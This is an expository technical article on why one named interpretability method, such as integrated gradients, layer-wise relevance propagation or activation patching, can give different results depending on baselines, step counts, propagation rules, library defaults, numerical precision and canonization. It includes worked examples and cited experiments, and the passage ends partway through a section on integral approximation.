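# Implementation variance in interpretability: when the same method gives different results

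## What the name of an interpretability method leaves open

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. The name of a method, such as integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation or activation patching, covers a family of calculations. To run one, a researcher must choose details such as a reference input, a rule for passing scores between layers, the software and the number format for the arithmetic. Implementation variance means differences in the results of one named method that come from its settings, code or arithmetic when the model, input and question are held fixed.

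Suppose a developer examines the inside of a language model and reports that one component does not drive deceptive answers. That finding depends on many choices. The developer had to decide what counts as a component, which could be a single attention head (a unit that moves information between words), a whole layer, or a direction in the layer's activations (the numbers the network computes along the way). Someone chose the prompts and labelled some of the answers deceptive. Someone also chose which word to switch the component off at and what to replace its value with, such as zeros, an average, or the value from a different prompt. The developer could measure the effect on the model's raw output scores or on its probabilities, and needed a cutoff below which an effect counts as none. The result can also depend on the library version, batch size and numerical precision, which the developer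 may never have considered.

Negative claims like this one can easily result from a mistake. The measured effect is small when a component does nothing, but also when the researcher measures at the wrong word or a bug skips the replacement step.

### Attribution

An attribution is a score for each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, that measures how much the feature contributed to the model's output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients (IG), which computes the score for feature $i$ as

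$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \bar g_i\,(x_i - x'_i), \qquad \bar g_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(p(\alpha)\big)\,d\alpha, \qquad p(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$$

Here $F$ is the model's output as a single number (the probability of one label, say), $x$ is the input and $x'$ is the baseline, the reference input that $x$ is compared with. For images the baseline is often plain black. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $p(\alpha)$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The fraction is the gradient, the rate at which $F$ changes at that point when only feature $i$ changes. The integral averages this gradient along the line, and the formula multiplies the average, $\bar g_i$, by how much the feature changes from baseline to input. The scores of all the features add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

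The score that integrated gradients gives a feature depends on the baseline. One example is a toy network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which Sundararajan and colleagues use to show a flaw in plain gradients. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat afterwards. For the input $x = 2$ and a baseline of 0, the average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the feature gets a score of 1. With a baseline of 1, it gets a score of 0, because the output doesn't change between the baseline and the input. Both scores satisfy completeness.

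Software approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into $m$ equal steps, take the gradient at the far end of each step and average the gradients. They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They also recommend checking that the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ and raising $m$ if they don't. The difference between the sum of the scores and $F(x) - F(x')$ is called the convergence delta.

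Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gets its scores by another route. It starts from the model's output and hands that quantity, the "relevance", backward through the layers until it reaches the input. Under the version known as the epsilon rule, neuron $j$ passes to neuron $i$ in the layer below it the share

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$$

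where $R_j$ is the relevance that neuron $j$ holds, $x_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight connecting the two, and $b_j$ is neuron $j$'s bias, a constant added to its input. The sign of zero counts as positive. Each neuron then adds up the shares it receives from above. The small number $\varepsilon$ stops the fraction from blowing up when $z_j$ is close to zero, at the price of absorbing some relevance on the way, as the bias does too.

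*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) presents LRP as a set of constraints and notes that several algorithms with different solutions can meet them. Even under a single LRP rule, the epsilon rule, results depend on the value of $\varepsilon$. The software library Zennit has listed a default of 0.000001, while *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, sets $\varepsilon = 1$ for its final layer. With the Zennit default, two neurons without bias, one with $z_j = 2$ and one with $z_j = 0.1$, both pass on practically all of their relevance. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the first passes on two thirds and the second about 9%, so the setting can change which features rank highest as well as the overall scale.

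### Patching, circuits and probes

Attribution assigns credit to inputs. Activation patching goes inside the network and intervenes. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and saves the activations, then runs it on a corrupted prompt that doesn't, with one component's activation swapped for the saved value. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the usual score as

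$$\Delta_F(k) = F\big(M^{(k)}_{\text{patched}}(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - F\big(M(x_{\text{corr}})\big)$$

where $M$ is the model, $x_{\text{corr}}$ is the corrupted prompt, $k$ is the component, $M^{(k)}_{\text{patched}}$ is the model with the swap in place, and $F$ is now a measure of the behaviour, such as the gap between the raw scores of two possible answers. A large value suggests that $k$ contributes. The developer's claim about deception would rest on a value near zero. The corruption, meaning the altered input or substitute activation that supplies the contrast, is open, and so is $F$. Lan and colleagues warn that a change of $F$ can reorder the components by importance, which is a matter for the experiments on patching settings.

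Researchers patch many components in turn to try to isolate a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they say carries out a behaviour. Lan and colleagues treat the model as a graph and the circuit as a part of that graph. They also require the circuit to be minimal, meaning that removing any component from it should make its behaviour a worse match for the full model's. The Jaccard index compares two proposed circuits by dividing the number of components they share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of ten components each, with five in common, score 5/15, or a third.

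A probe is a simpler method. It is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. The simplest kind multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds up the results and checks which side of a threshold the total falls on. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, notes that companies now run probes as misuse monitors in production, because a probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway. A probe can detect a property that the model never uses, so a probe alone can't support a claim about what drives an answer.

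### Where disagreements come from

Now let two teams apply the same named method to the same model and input, and let them get different numbers.

Differences in results are easiest to trace when they come from a choice that both teams made deliberately and reported, and the standard example is the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists all zeros, the population average, a sample from the training data and a blurred copy of the image among the common options, and the IG formula accepts any of them. A reader who sees "black image" in one paper and "blurred image" in the other can first check whether the baseline explains the difference in results.

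Often, though, nobody chose the settings, because the software came with defaults. These differ between libraries, and "we used integrated gradients" would accurately describe all three of the following set-ups. According to Captum's *Integrated Gradients* page, that library uses a baseline of zero if the user supplies none, takes 50 steps and approximates the integral with Gauss–Legendre quadrature. It returns the convergence delta only on request. PyHealth, a library for medical data, also takes 50 steps by default, but its baseline is an "unknown" token for inputs such as diagnosis codes, and 0.01 for continuous measurements. A usage example in PyHealth's documentation gives the default baseline as zero, so an author who copied that line into a methods section would report the wrong one. Interpreto's *Integrated Gradients* page, for language models, gives a default of 10 interpolations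 and averages the scores of the tokens (word fragments) that make up each word. If a word splits into three tokens that score 0.2 each, the word gets 0.2 where a sum would give 0.6, and the word scores no longer add up to the change in output.

Researchers can also make a choice by convention without noticing it. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) examines sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into many candidate features, called latents. To test whether a latent matters, researchers switch it off and see how the model's predictions change, by convention at the token where the latent is most active. But that token depends on the autoencoder. Noël trained six autoencoders for Google's Gemma-2-2B from the same starting point, varying one small fitting choice, and any two of them had the same most active token for only 13.9% of latents.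 When each autoencoder was measured at its own most active tokens, 7.6% of the variance appeared to reflect real differences between autoencoders in how much particular latents matter. When all were measured at the same tokens, that figure fell to a level Noël could not distinguish from zero. An earlier draft hadn't reported the convention because, in Noël's words, "it did not look like a choice". That draft had concluded that causal importance is not a property of the latent, which the corrected analysis did not support.

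Coding errors are a different case because nobody would defend them once they were found. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports one in code that attributes a quantity to individual attention heads. The heads' contributions should reconstruct that quantity, so the ratio of the reconstructed value to the actual value should be 1. On OLMo-3, which orders its normalisation steps differently, the ratio was 3.05. Handling the normalisation exactly brought it to 0.9999, and the project added a check that rejects reconstructions that are too high as well as too low.

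*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports a bug that was harder to notice than that one. It had a modest effect on the numbers, but fixing it reversed the paper's central conclusion. A small error can do this when the two results being compared are close. The reversal was visible because the project had kept its tables from before the fix.

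The remaining source of variance is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On a graphics processor, that order can depend on the batch size, which is how many inputs the machine handles at once. Khatri measured how this affects probes on three language models. In bfloat16, a compact 16-bit format, changing the batch size alone moved the activations by a median of about 1%. On prompts, across all the changes of batch size and precision, the flip rate (the share of individual verdicts that change between two configurations) was only 0.076%. In the more precise 32-bit format, with only the batch size varied, none of the 201,960 verdicts changed. During text generation, rounding sometimes made a model choose a different word, and where the text had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts flipped. Most of that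 figure is not implementation variance in the probe, because the probe is by then reading a different input.

The definition excludes variation that comes from the data sample, from retraining the measuring instrument, or from retraining the model itself, which changes the thing under study. In Noël's experiment, the 13.9% figure became 18.1% when measured on a quarter of the text. Noël also cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders that differed only in their random seed shared roughly 30% of their features. Researchers can handle all of this variation by repeating the measurement over more samples and seeds and reporting an error bar. That error bar doesn't capture the effect of a default baseline, because the baseline is the same in every run.

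Disagreement between methods with different names is also a large, separate subject. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Implementation variance is not implementation invariance

Implementation invariance is an axiom for attribution methods that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed. It requires a method to give the same attributions for any two networks that give the same output for every possible input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states it as a requirement that attributions depend only on the mathematical mapping from inputs to outputs. Despite its name, the axiom is not the opposite of implementation variance, because "implementation" here refers to how the network is built, not to the code that computes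 the attribution.

IG satisfies the axiom, because gradients depend only on the function. Its scores can still differ from one library to the next. Take $F(x) = x^3$ with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. However a network computes the cube, the exact IG score is 1. Now approximate the integral with 50 steps:

| Way of approximating the integral | Score |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the far end of each step | 1.0302 |
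| Plain average over all 51 points | 1.0100 |
| Trapezoidal rule | 1.0002 |
| Gradient at the middle of each step | 0.9999 |
| Gauss–Legendre quadrature, 50 points | 1.0000 |

Every rule in the table is in use somewhere. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) reports that innsight and Zennit use the far end of each step, while the deeplift package uses the middle. PyHealth's code computes the plain average, Xplique's *Integrated Gradients* page specifies the trapezoidal rule, and Captum defaults to Gauss–Legendre. The differences are tiny for a smooth function of one variable. But a deep network is far less smooth, and the errors need not be proportional across its many features, so they can change how the features rank. PyHealth's documentation and Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* both list implementation invariance among the properties of IG. This is true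 of the integral, but a user could easily assume it is also true of the software.

A method that fails the implementation invariance axiom can still show almost no implementation variance, just as one that satisfies it can show a lot. LRP fails the axiom, and Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of equivalent networks that receive different LRP scores. Yet when the innsight developers ran LRP on small untrained networks, with some adjustment to make the rules the same, their results differed from those of Captum and Zennit by well under 0.000001.

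### When a difference is an error

A difference between two results is an error when both calculations estimate the same quantity. The five scores in the table all approximate one integral whose value is exactly 1, so 1.0302 is wrong by 0.0302, and more steps will shrink the gap. In the toy network with two baselines, the scores of 1 and 0 are both exact. More computation won't bring them closer, because one compares the input with $x = 0$ and the other with $x = 1$. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements of this kind to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference, the path from reference to input, the range of perturbations, and the rule for passing scores through the network. They argue that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, since the answer depends on which assumptions one prefers.

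A practical way to tell the cases apart is to take more steps, use higher precision, and see whether the two results converge. If they do, the gap came from approximation or rounding. If they don't, either the definitions differ or one implementation has a bug, and the only way to find out which is to read the code. The innsight developers had to do this when one LRP rule gave clearly different scores in their package and in innvestigate, but only for networks with bias terms. The two packages turned out to handle the positive and negative parts of the bias differently. A completeness check would not settle every such case, because it can catch a ratio of 3.05 but will pass whatever baseline is used.

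The developer is still responsible for a claim that is too broad. "This component does not drive deceptive answers" doesn't specify a corruption, so a reader will take it to hold for any reasonable one. If the patching score is near zero with one corruption and large with another, both scores may be correct, but the claim is still wrong and must be narrowed to one kind of contrast. Lan and colleagues describe a case where two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that they weren't comparable because of how each had run its experiments.

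### Reproduction, replication and safety cases

Reproduction means re-running the original code on the original data to check whether they give the reported result. Khatri did this internally, repeating the whole sweep of probe training and evaluation on stored activations, and got exactly the same accuracies. That rules out randomness in that part of the pipeline, but not a mistake in the code, because re-running the code repeats the mistake.

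Replication means testing the same claim with independently written code or with new data. It is harder to do than rerunning the original code, and a failure is harder to interpret. Noël followed the published specification to rebuild another team's detector for latents that respond to a single token, and found such latents at only 0.41 to 0.44 times the reported rate, on what seemed to be four times as much text. The discrepancy is still unexplained. It could come from an unstated default, a bug in either implementation, or the difference in data, and the published specification alone isn't enough to determine which.

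Both matter for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The sentence about deceptive answers could appear in a safety case as a single supporting claim, several steps removed from the experiment, and be read by someone who has no access to the model. That reader can't tell which experiment to repeat without knowing the corruption, the token position, the metric and the software version.

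## Proofs that equivalent networks can receive different explanations

Some disagreements follow from a method's own rules, so a researcher can find them without running any software. The clearest cases involve the implementation invariance axiom, which requires functionally equivalent networks to get the same attributions. Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, even if one has more layers or does its arithmetic in a different order.

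In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) argued that attributions should depend only on what a network computes, and a year later Sundararajan and colleagues made this an axiom. They reasoned that attribution means dividing the credit for an output among the inputs, which doesn't involve the network's internals. A network with more parameters than it needs can compute the same function with several settings of its weights, and the random starting point of training may decide which one it ends up with. They also worried that an explanation that changed with the starting point would be hard to use.

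### Why integrated gradients satisfies the axiom

IG inherits the property from gradients, which depend only on the function. Software does go through the network's internals to calculate them. If the output $y$ depends on an intermediate quantity $h$, and $h$ depends on an input $x$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dy}{dx} = \frac{dy}{dh}\times\frac{dh}{dx}$$

and the product comes out the same whichever $h$ the network happens to use. Equivalent networks therefore get the same IG scores for the same baseline, apart from errors in approximating the integral.

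LRP passes shares of relevance back through the network instead of gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues describe these shares as "discrete gradients", ratios between finite changes, and say that the chain rule fails for them. Their supporting inequality doesn't show this, because the change in $h$ appears in both a numerator and a denominator and cancels. The problem arises when a neuron has several inputs and a rule has to divide the neuron's relevance among them.

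Their counterexample has two inputs:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

When $x_1$ is at least 1, the two networks have equal expressions inside the outer ReLU. When $x_1$ is below 1, both networks output 0. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, both output 1, and IG with a zero baseline gives $x_1$ a score of 1.5 and $x_2$ a score of −0.5 in both networks.

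LRP's scores depend on how it handles the constant −1, which is a bias. Under the epsilon rule from the previous section, with the bias in the denominator and $\varepsilon$ close to zero, both networks get scores of 3 and −1, and the bias absorbs the remaining −1. If the rule leaves the bias out of the denominator, the inputs take over its share, so $f$ gets 1.5 and −0.5 while $g$ gets 2 and −1. The pair is therefore a counterexample only for the version of LRP that leaves the bias out. Bias handling was also the difference between the innsight and innvestigate packages.

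The epsilon rule passes this test for a general reason. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) notes that the simplest setting of LRP in a ReLU network is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient, and that product depends only on the function the network computes. LRP breaks the axiom when its rules depart from the gradient calculation.

### A product of three numbers

One such rule divides relevance when a network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, a case that the epsilon rule for weighted sums doesn't cover. A variant called AttnLRP assigns half the relevance to each factor, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*.

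*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that LRP can explain a product of three factors differently depending on the order in which the network multiplies them. Let $y = x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so $y = 24$. If one network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, LRP works backward and splits the 24 equally between $x_1x_2$ and $x_3$, then splits the first 12 equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. This gives 6 to $x_1$, 6 to $x_2$ and 12 to $x_3$. If another network computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, LRP gives 12 to $x_1$ and 6 each to $x_2$ and $x_3$.

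IG gives the same attributions wherever the brackets are placed. With a zero baseline, the gradient for $x_1$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line is $3\alpha \times 4\alpha = 12\alpha^2$. This averages 4, and multiplying by $x_1$'s distance of 2 from the baseline gives 8. The other two inputs also get 8.

| Method | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-split LRP on $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
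| Equal-split LRP on $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| IG, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out, removed input set to 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Leave-one-out removes one input at a time and records how much the output falls. It depends only on outputs, so it satisfies the axiom too.

A third network could compute $(x_1x_3)x_2$, which would give $x_2$ the highest score. Any of the three inputs can therefore rank as most important, depending on where a programmer put the brackets. The LRP scores add up to 24 every time, so checking the total would not catch the problem. Checking the total tests a different property, conservation, which requires each layer to pass on all the relevance it receives. *HiLRP* (2026) proves conservation for a set of LRP rules for image transformers, except for the relevance that biases and stabilizing constants absorb. Such a proof is useful for checking code, but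 it doesn't imply invariance.

### Rules that favour positive contributions

The LRP rules that researchers use for images treat positive and negative contributions differently. The gamma rule adds extra weight to the positive ones:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}\,(w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+)}\,R_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of a neuron in the lower layer, $w_{jk}$ is its weight into neuron $k$ above, $w_{jk}^+$ is that weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$. With $\gamma = 0$, this rule is the epsilon rule without its stabilizer. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, it becomes the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions. The alpha-beta rule distributes $\alpha$ times the neuron's relevance among the positive contributions and $-\beta$ times among the negative ones, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$.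 Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives z-plus again.

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 3 and three inputs that contribute +3, +1 and −1, with positive activations and no bias:

| Rule | Input contributing +3 | Input contributing +1 | Input contributing −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon$ near 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 2.81 | 0.94 | −0.75 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 4.5 | 1.5 | −3 |
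| Z-plus | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 3, but these differences build up over many layers. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) tried several values of $\gamma$ on two image classifiers, VGG19 and ResNet152. They gave the classifiers grids of four pictures and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the picture of that class. Values of $\gamma$ up to 0.01 did poorly, especially at the input layer, while larger values and z-plus did well. Rao and colleagues think this is because suppressing negative contributions preserves the signs that relevance had at the last layer. They don't think it shows that z-plus reflects the computation better.

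Rao and colleagues also prove that z-plus can give badly wrong explanations. In one of their set-ups, each picture in the grid has its own classifier with no connections to the other three pictures, so those pictures cannot affect its output. They then insert an extra linear layer before the classifier. Most of this layer carries the original calculation forward. Two further neurons add up all the activations from the disconnected pictures, one with a plus sign and one with a minus sign, and both feed into the classifier with the same weight. Their contributions cancel, so the output is unchanged for every input.

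Suppose the right picture contributes 2 to a neuron in the classifier, and the activations from the other three pictures add up to 100. The neuron now receives 2 + 100 − 100, which is still 2. But z-plus leaves out the −100, so the right picture gets 2/102 of the relevance, or about 2%, and the remaining 98% goes to pictures that have no influence on the answer. Under the epsilon rule, the two large terms cancel again as relevance is propagated backward, and the other three pictures get zero. IG also gives them zero, because their gradients are zero.

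Rao and colleagues' heat maps for VGG19 shift in the same way. The example proves that a region can have a high z-plus score and no influence. It doesn't show how often LRP misleads in practice, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a layer.

### Two ways to handle attention

Language models are mostly transformers, which move information between tokens by a mechanism called attention. Each token's activations produce a query, a key and a value. Collecting these into tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the network computes

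$$O = AV, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. The softmax function turns each row of raw scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weights $A$ say how much each token takes from the others, and they depend on the input just as the values do.

Ali and colleagues proposed a rule in 2022, now known as CP-LRP, that treats $A$ as a constant, so all the relevance goes through the values and none reaches the queries and keys. *AttnLRP* (2024) argues that propagation rules tailored to each operation allow more faithful explanations. Its rule gives half the relevance to $V$ and half to $A$, propagates $A$'s half back through the softmax, and splits the result equally between $Q$ and $K$.

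Arras and colleagues point out that the softmax step doesn't conserve relevance. If two raw scores are both 1, their weights are ½ each. If each weight then has a relevance of 1, the rule passes none of it on to the scores. They consider this defensible because a softmax gives non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output behaves like a bias.

Researchers currently use both conventions. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopts the AttnLRP rules, while *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes a recent method that holds the attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does.

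### The test on linear attention

You et al. tested whether the three-factor problem occurs in a trained network. They removed the softmax, which leaves a product of three tables, $QK^\top V$. A program can compute this as $(QK^\top)V$ or as $Q(K^\top V)$. They built one network for each order, gave both the same weights, and trained on handwritten digits from MNIST, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. Accuracy was 85%.

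With 196 pixels and an embedding of 32 numbers per pixel, computing $K^\top V$ first takes about a sixth as many multiplications, so a programmer could easily switch the order to save time. A user who loaded the weights would regard both versions as the same model. The broken axiom then leads to implementation variance, because two codebases running the same named method on the same model get different attributions.

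You et al. correlated the two networks' attributions for each image and averaged the results. The average was 1.0 for IG and 0.79 for AttnLRP. Standard attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, which rules out this particular regrouping. You et al. suggest that standard attention may also break the axiom, but their experiment doesn't test this.

They also compared each method with leave-one-out scores, computed by setting one pixel at a time to zero. AttnLRP showed almost no agreement with these scores, correlating at 0.07 in one network and −0.07 in the other. IG correlated at −0.37 in both. The minus sign may be partly an artefact, since they divided each map by its total, and a negative total flips the map's signs. Either way, IG's maps agreed perfectly across the two networks but poorly with the leave-one-out scores, so a method can pass the invariance test without being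 accurate.

Sundararajan and colleagues note that the gradient can be added up along any path from baseline to input, and that every such method satisfies implementation invariance. In the three-factor example, one path raises $x_1$ from 0 to 2, then $x_2$ from 0 to 3, then $x_3$ from 0 to 4. The output stays at zero until the last step, so $x_3$ gets all 24 and the others get nothing. These scores satisfy the axiom just as IG's scores of 8, 8 and 8 do. IG is the only path method that also always gives the same score to inputs that play the same role and have the same values.

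### When the evaluation metrics disagree

You et al. then compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP on versions of BERT, a 12-layer transformer, trained to tell positive from negative reviews. They used single sentences from the SST dataset and longer film reviews from IMDB. One measure was again the correlation with leave-one-out scores. Another removes tokens in order of relevance and records the effect on the model's output. The output should stay high when the least relevant tokens are removed first and fall quickly when the most relevant are, so a larger gap between the two is better.

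| Data and method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Removal gap |
|---|---|---|
| SST, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| SST, CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| SST, leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| IMDB, AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| IMDB, CP-LRP | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| IMDB, leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP does much better on correlation and AttnLRP does slightly better on the removal gap, so a researcher choosing between the two rules would pick a different one depending on the measure. On IMDB, CP-LRP does better on both measures, though by only 0.01 on correlation.

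Leave-one-out also does worse on the removal gap than either version of LRP, and on IMDB it gets less than half their score, so it is an odd standard to judge them by. Redundancy may explain its low scores. If a review says "terrible" twice, deleting either word alone may change little, so leave-one-out gives both low importance, but deleting both could change the prediction.

The two rules can also be combined. When You and colleagues applied the CP-LRP treatment in the last six layers and the AttnLRP treatment in the first six, the correlation on SST reached 0.55, slightly higher than with CP-LRP in every layer. The rule used in each layer is therefore another setting for researchers to choose and report.

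Leave-one-out requires choosing what "removing" an input means. For text, You et al. hid each token using the model's attention mask, and they warn that this may produce inputs unlike any the model saw in training. In the three-factor example, setting each input to 0 in turn gives all three a score of 24, while setting each to 1 gives scores of 12, 16 and 18. Leave-one-out always satisfies the axiom, but its scores depend on the replacement value much as IG's depend on the baseline.

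### Canonization

The main reply to these proofs is canonization, which means rewriting every network into a standard form before applying LRP. If equivalent networks all end up in the same form, they get the same explanation.

Its usual target is batch normalization, a layer that rescales activations to make training more stable. After training, the mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ that it uses are fixed, so the layer only multiplies by one constant and adds another. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, give the formulas for merging it into a linear layer that comes just before it:

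$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{w_{BN}}{\sqrt{v+\delta}}\,w_L, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{w_{BN}}{\sqrt{v+\delta}}\,(b_L - \mu) + b_{BN}$$

Here $w_L$ and $b_L$ are the linear layer's weights and bias, $w_{BN}$ and $b_{BN}$ are the learned scale and shift of the normalization, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The output doesn't change.

Merging a linear layer with the normalization layer that follows it can completely change the explanation. Suppose two inputs contribute +3 and −1 to a linear neuron, which outputs 2. The normalization layer multiplies this by −1 and adds 5, giving 3. Some earlier versions of LRP skipped normalization layers when propagating relevance backward. In those versions, the z-plus rule sends all the relevance to the first input. In the merged layer, the contributions are −3 and +1, so any relevance that reaches the inputs goes to the second.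 The merged layer has the correct signs, because increasing the first contribution lowers the network's output.

In *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020) compared merging with skipping on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They judged the heat maps by eye and preferred the merged ones for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. For fully connected networks, where every neuron receives all the outputs of the layer below, both treatments produced unusable heat maps. These maps highlighted the whole centre of the image, even though the networks classified over 97% of digits correctly.

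Pahde and colleagues tested merging more systematically, on four kinds of image classifier and with several measures of explanation quality. It helped in most cases. For DenseNet-121 with one common combination of LRP rules, a faithfulness score based on blurring the most relevant regions rose from 0.26 to 0.33. But for EfficientNet-B0 with the alpha-beta combination, the same score fell from 0.29 to 0.20, and the share of relevance inside the object's bounding box fell from 0.79 to 0.73. They concluded that the alpha-beta combination itself was a poor choice for that network.

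In a further experiment they tried 2,592 configurations on a single network, varying $\gamma$ in four groups of layers, with and without merging. Different quality measures favoured different values of $\gamma$, and merging strongly affected which value was best in the early layers. Canonization is therefore another setting to report, because two teams that use the same LRP rules on the same network can get different explanations if only one merged the normalization layers.

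Canonization also works only on patterns that someone has listed. Multiplying out neighbouring linear layers would undo the rewrite by Rao and colleagues, because the plus and minus terms would cancel in the new weights. But a ReLU leaves non-negative activations unchanged, so someone could put one between those layers and copy such activations through it. The next layer could then add the sum from the disconnected pictures with one weight and subtract it with another. The output would be the same, and no rule for merging neighbouring linear layers would apply.

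Attention is harder still. Transformers mostly use layer normalization, which computes a new mean and variance for each input, so there are no constants to merge. The softmax isn't linear, and $AV$ multiplies two quantities that both change with the input. Pahde and colleagues left image transformers to future work. You and colleagues suggest treating a whole attention block as one unit. This might help because the result wouldn't depend on how a product is bracketed. For example, splitting 24 equally among three factors in a single step would give each of them 8. They haven't built such a rule for attention.

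*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the graph of individual operations that the software records, so users don't have to write separate code for each architecture. However, this also ties the result more closely to the way the programmer wrote the calculation.

### Should an explanation depend on the computation?

Supporters of LRP can answer that explanations should not have to satisfy the axiom. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) presents building the model's internal structure into the explanation as a strength of propagation methods. *Opportunities and limitations of explaining quantum machine learning* (2024) says these methods treat a prediction as the output of a computational graph rather than as a function, so the explanation is specific to that graph. On this view, if two networks reach the same answer by different steps, explanations of those steps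 should differ. Research on circuits relies on the same assumption, since a circuit in one network need not exist in an equivalent one.

This position is reasonable for someone who wants to know about the steps, but LRP then has to represent the steps correctly, and the proofs cast doubt on that too. The network that Rao and colleagues rewrote adds up the disconnected pictures and then subtracts them again, but z-plus counts only the addition. In the three-factor example, the order of multiplication is part of the computation, but it's hard to see why $x_3$ should get twice the credit for being multiplied in last.

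*When Explanations Lie* (2019) adds experimental evidence from a test that scrambles a network's learned weights, starting from the output end, and checks whether the explanation changes. It tested eight methods that replace the gradient with a custom backward signal, including LRP, and only DeepLIFT passed. If an explanation stays the same when later layers are scrambled, it can't be a good account of what those layers compute.

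The defence also limits what anyone can conclude from an LRP score. A claim that a model ignores part of its input is about behaviour, so it has to hold for every equivalent version of the network. Companies often merge layers and reorder operations before deployment to make a model run faster. A z-plus heat map from the research code may not match one from the deployed code, even if the two programs always produce the same outputs.

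## Sweeps of baseline and step count in integrated gradients

Integrated gradients satisfies the implementation invariance axiom, so two networks that compute the same function get the same scores if the integral is exact. Changing the baseline can still change the scores, and software adds some error when it approximates the integral with a sum.

### How the integral becomes a sum

Captum's source code shows the usual procedure. The program picks $m$ positions $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_m$ between 0 and 1, and a weight $w_k$ for each. It builds the inputs that lie at those positions on the line from baseline to input and calculates the gradient at each one. Then it adds up the weighted gradients and multiplies by the distance from baseline to input:

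$$\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\,\frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha_k(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}$$

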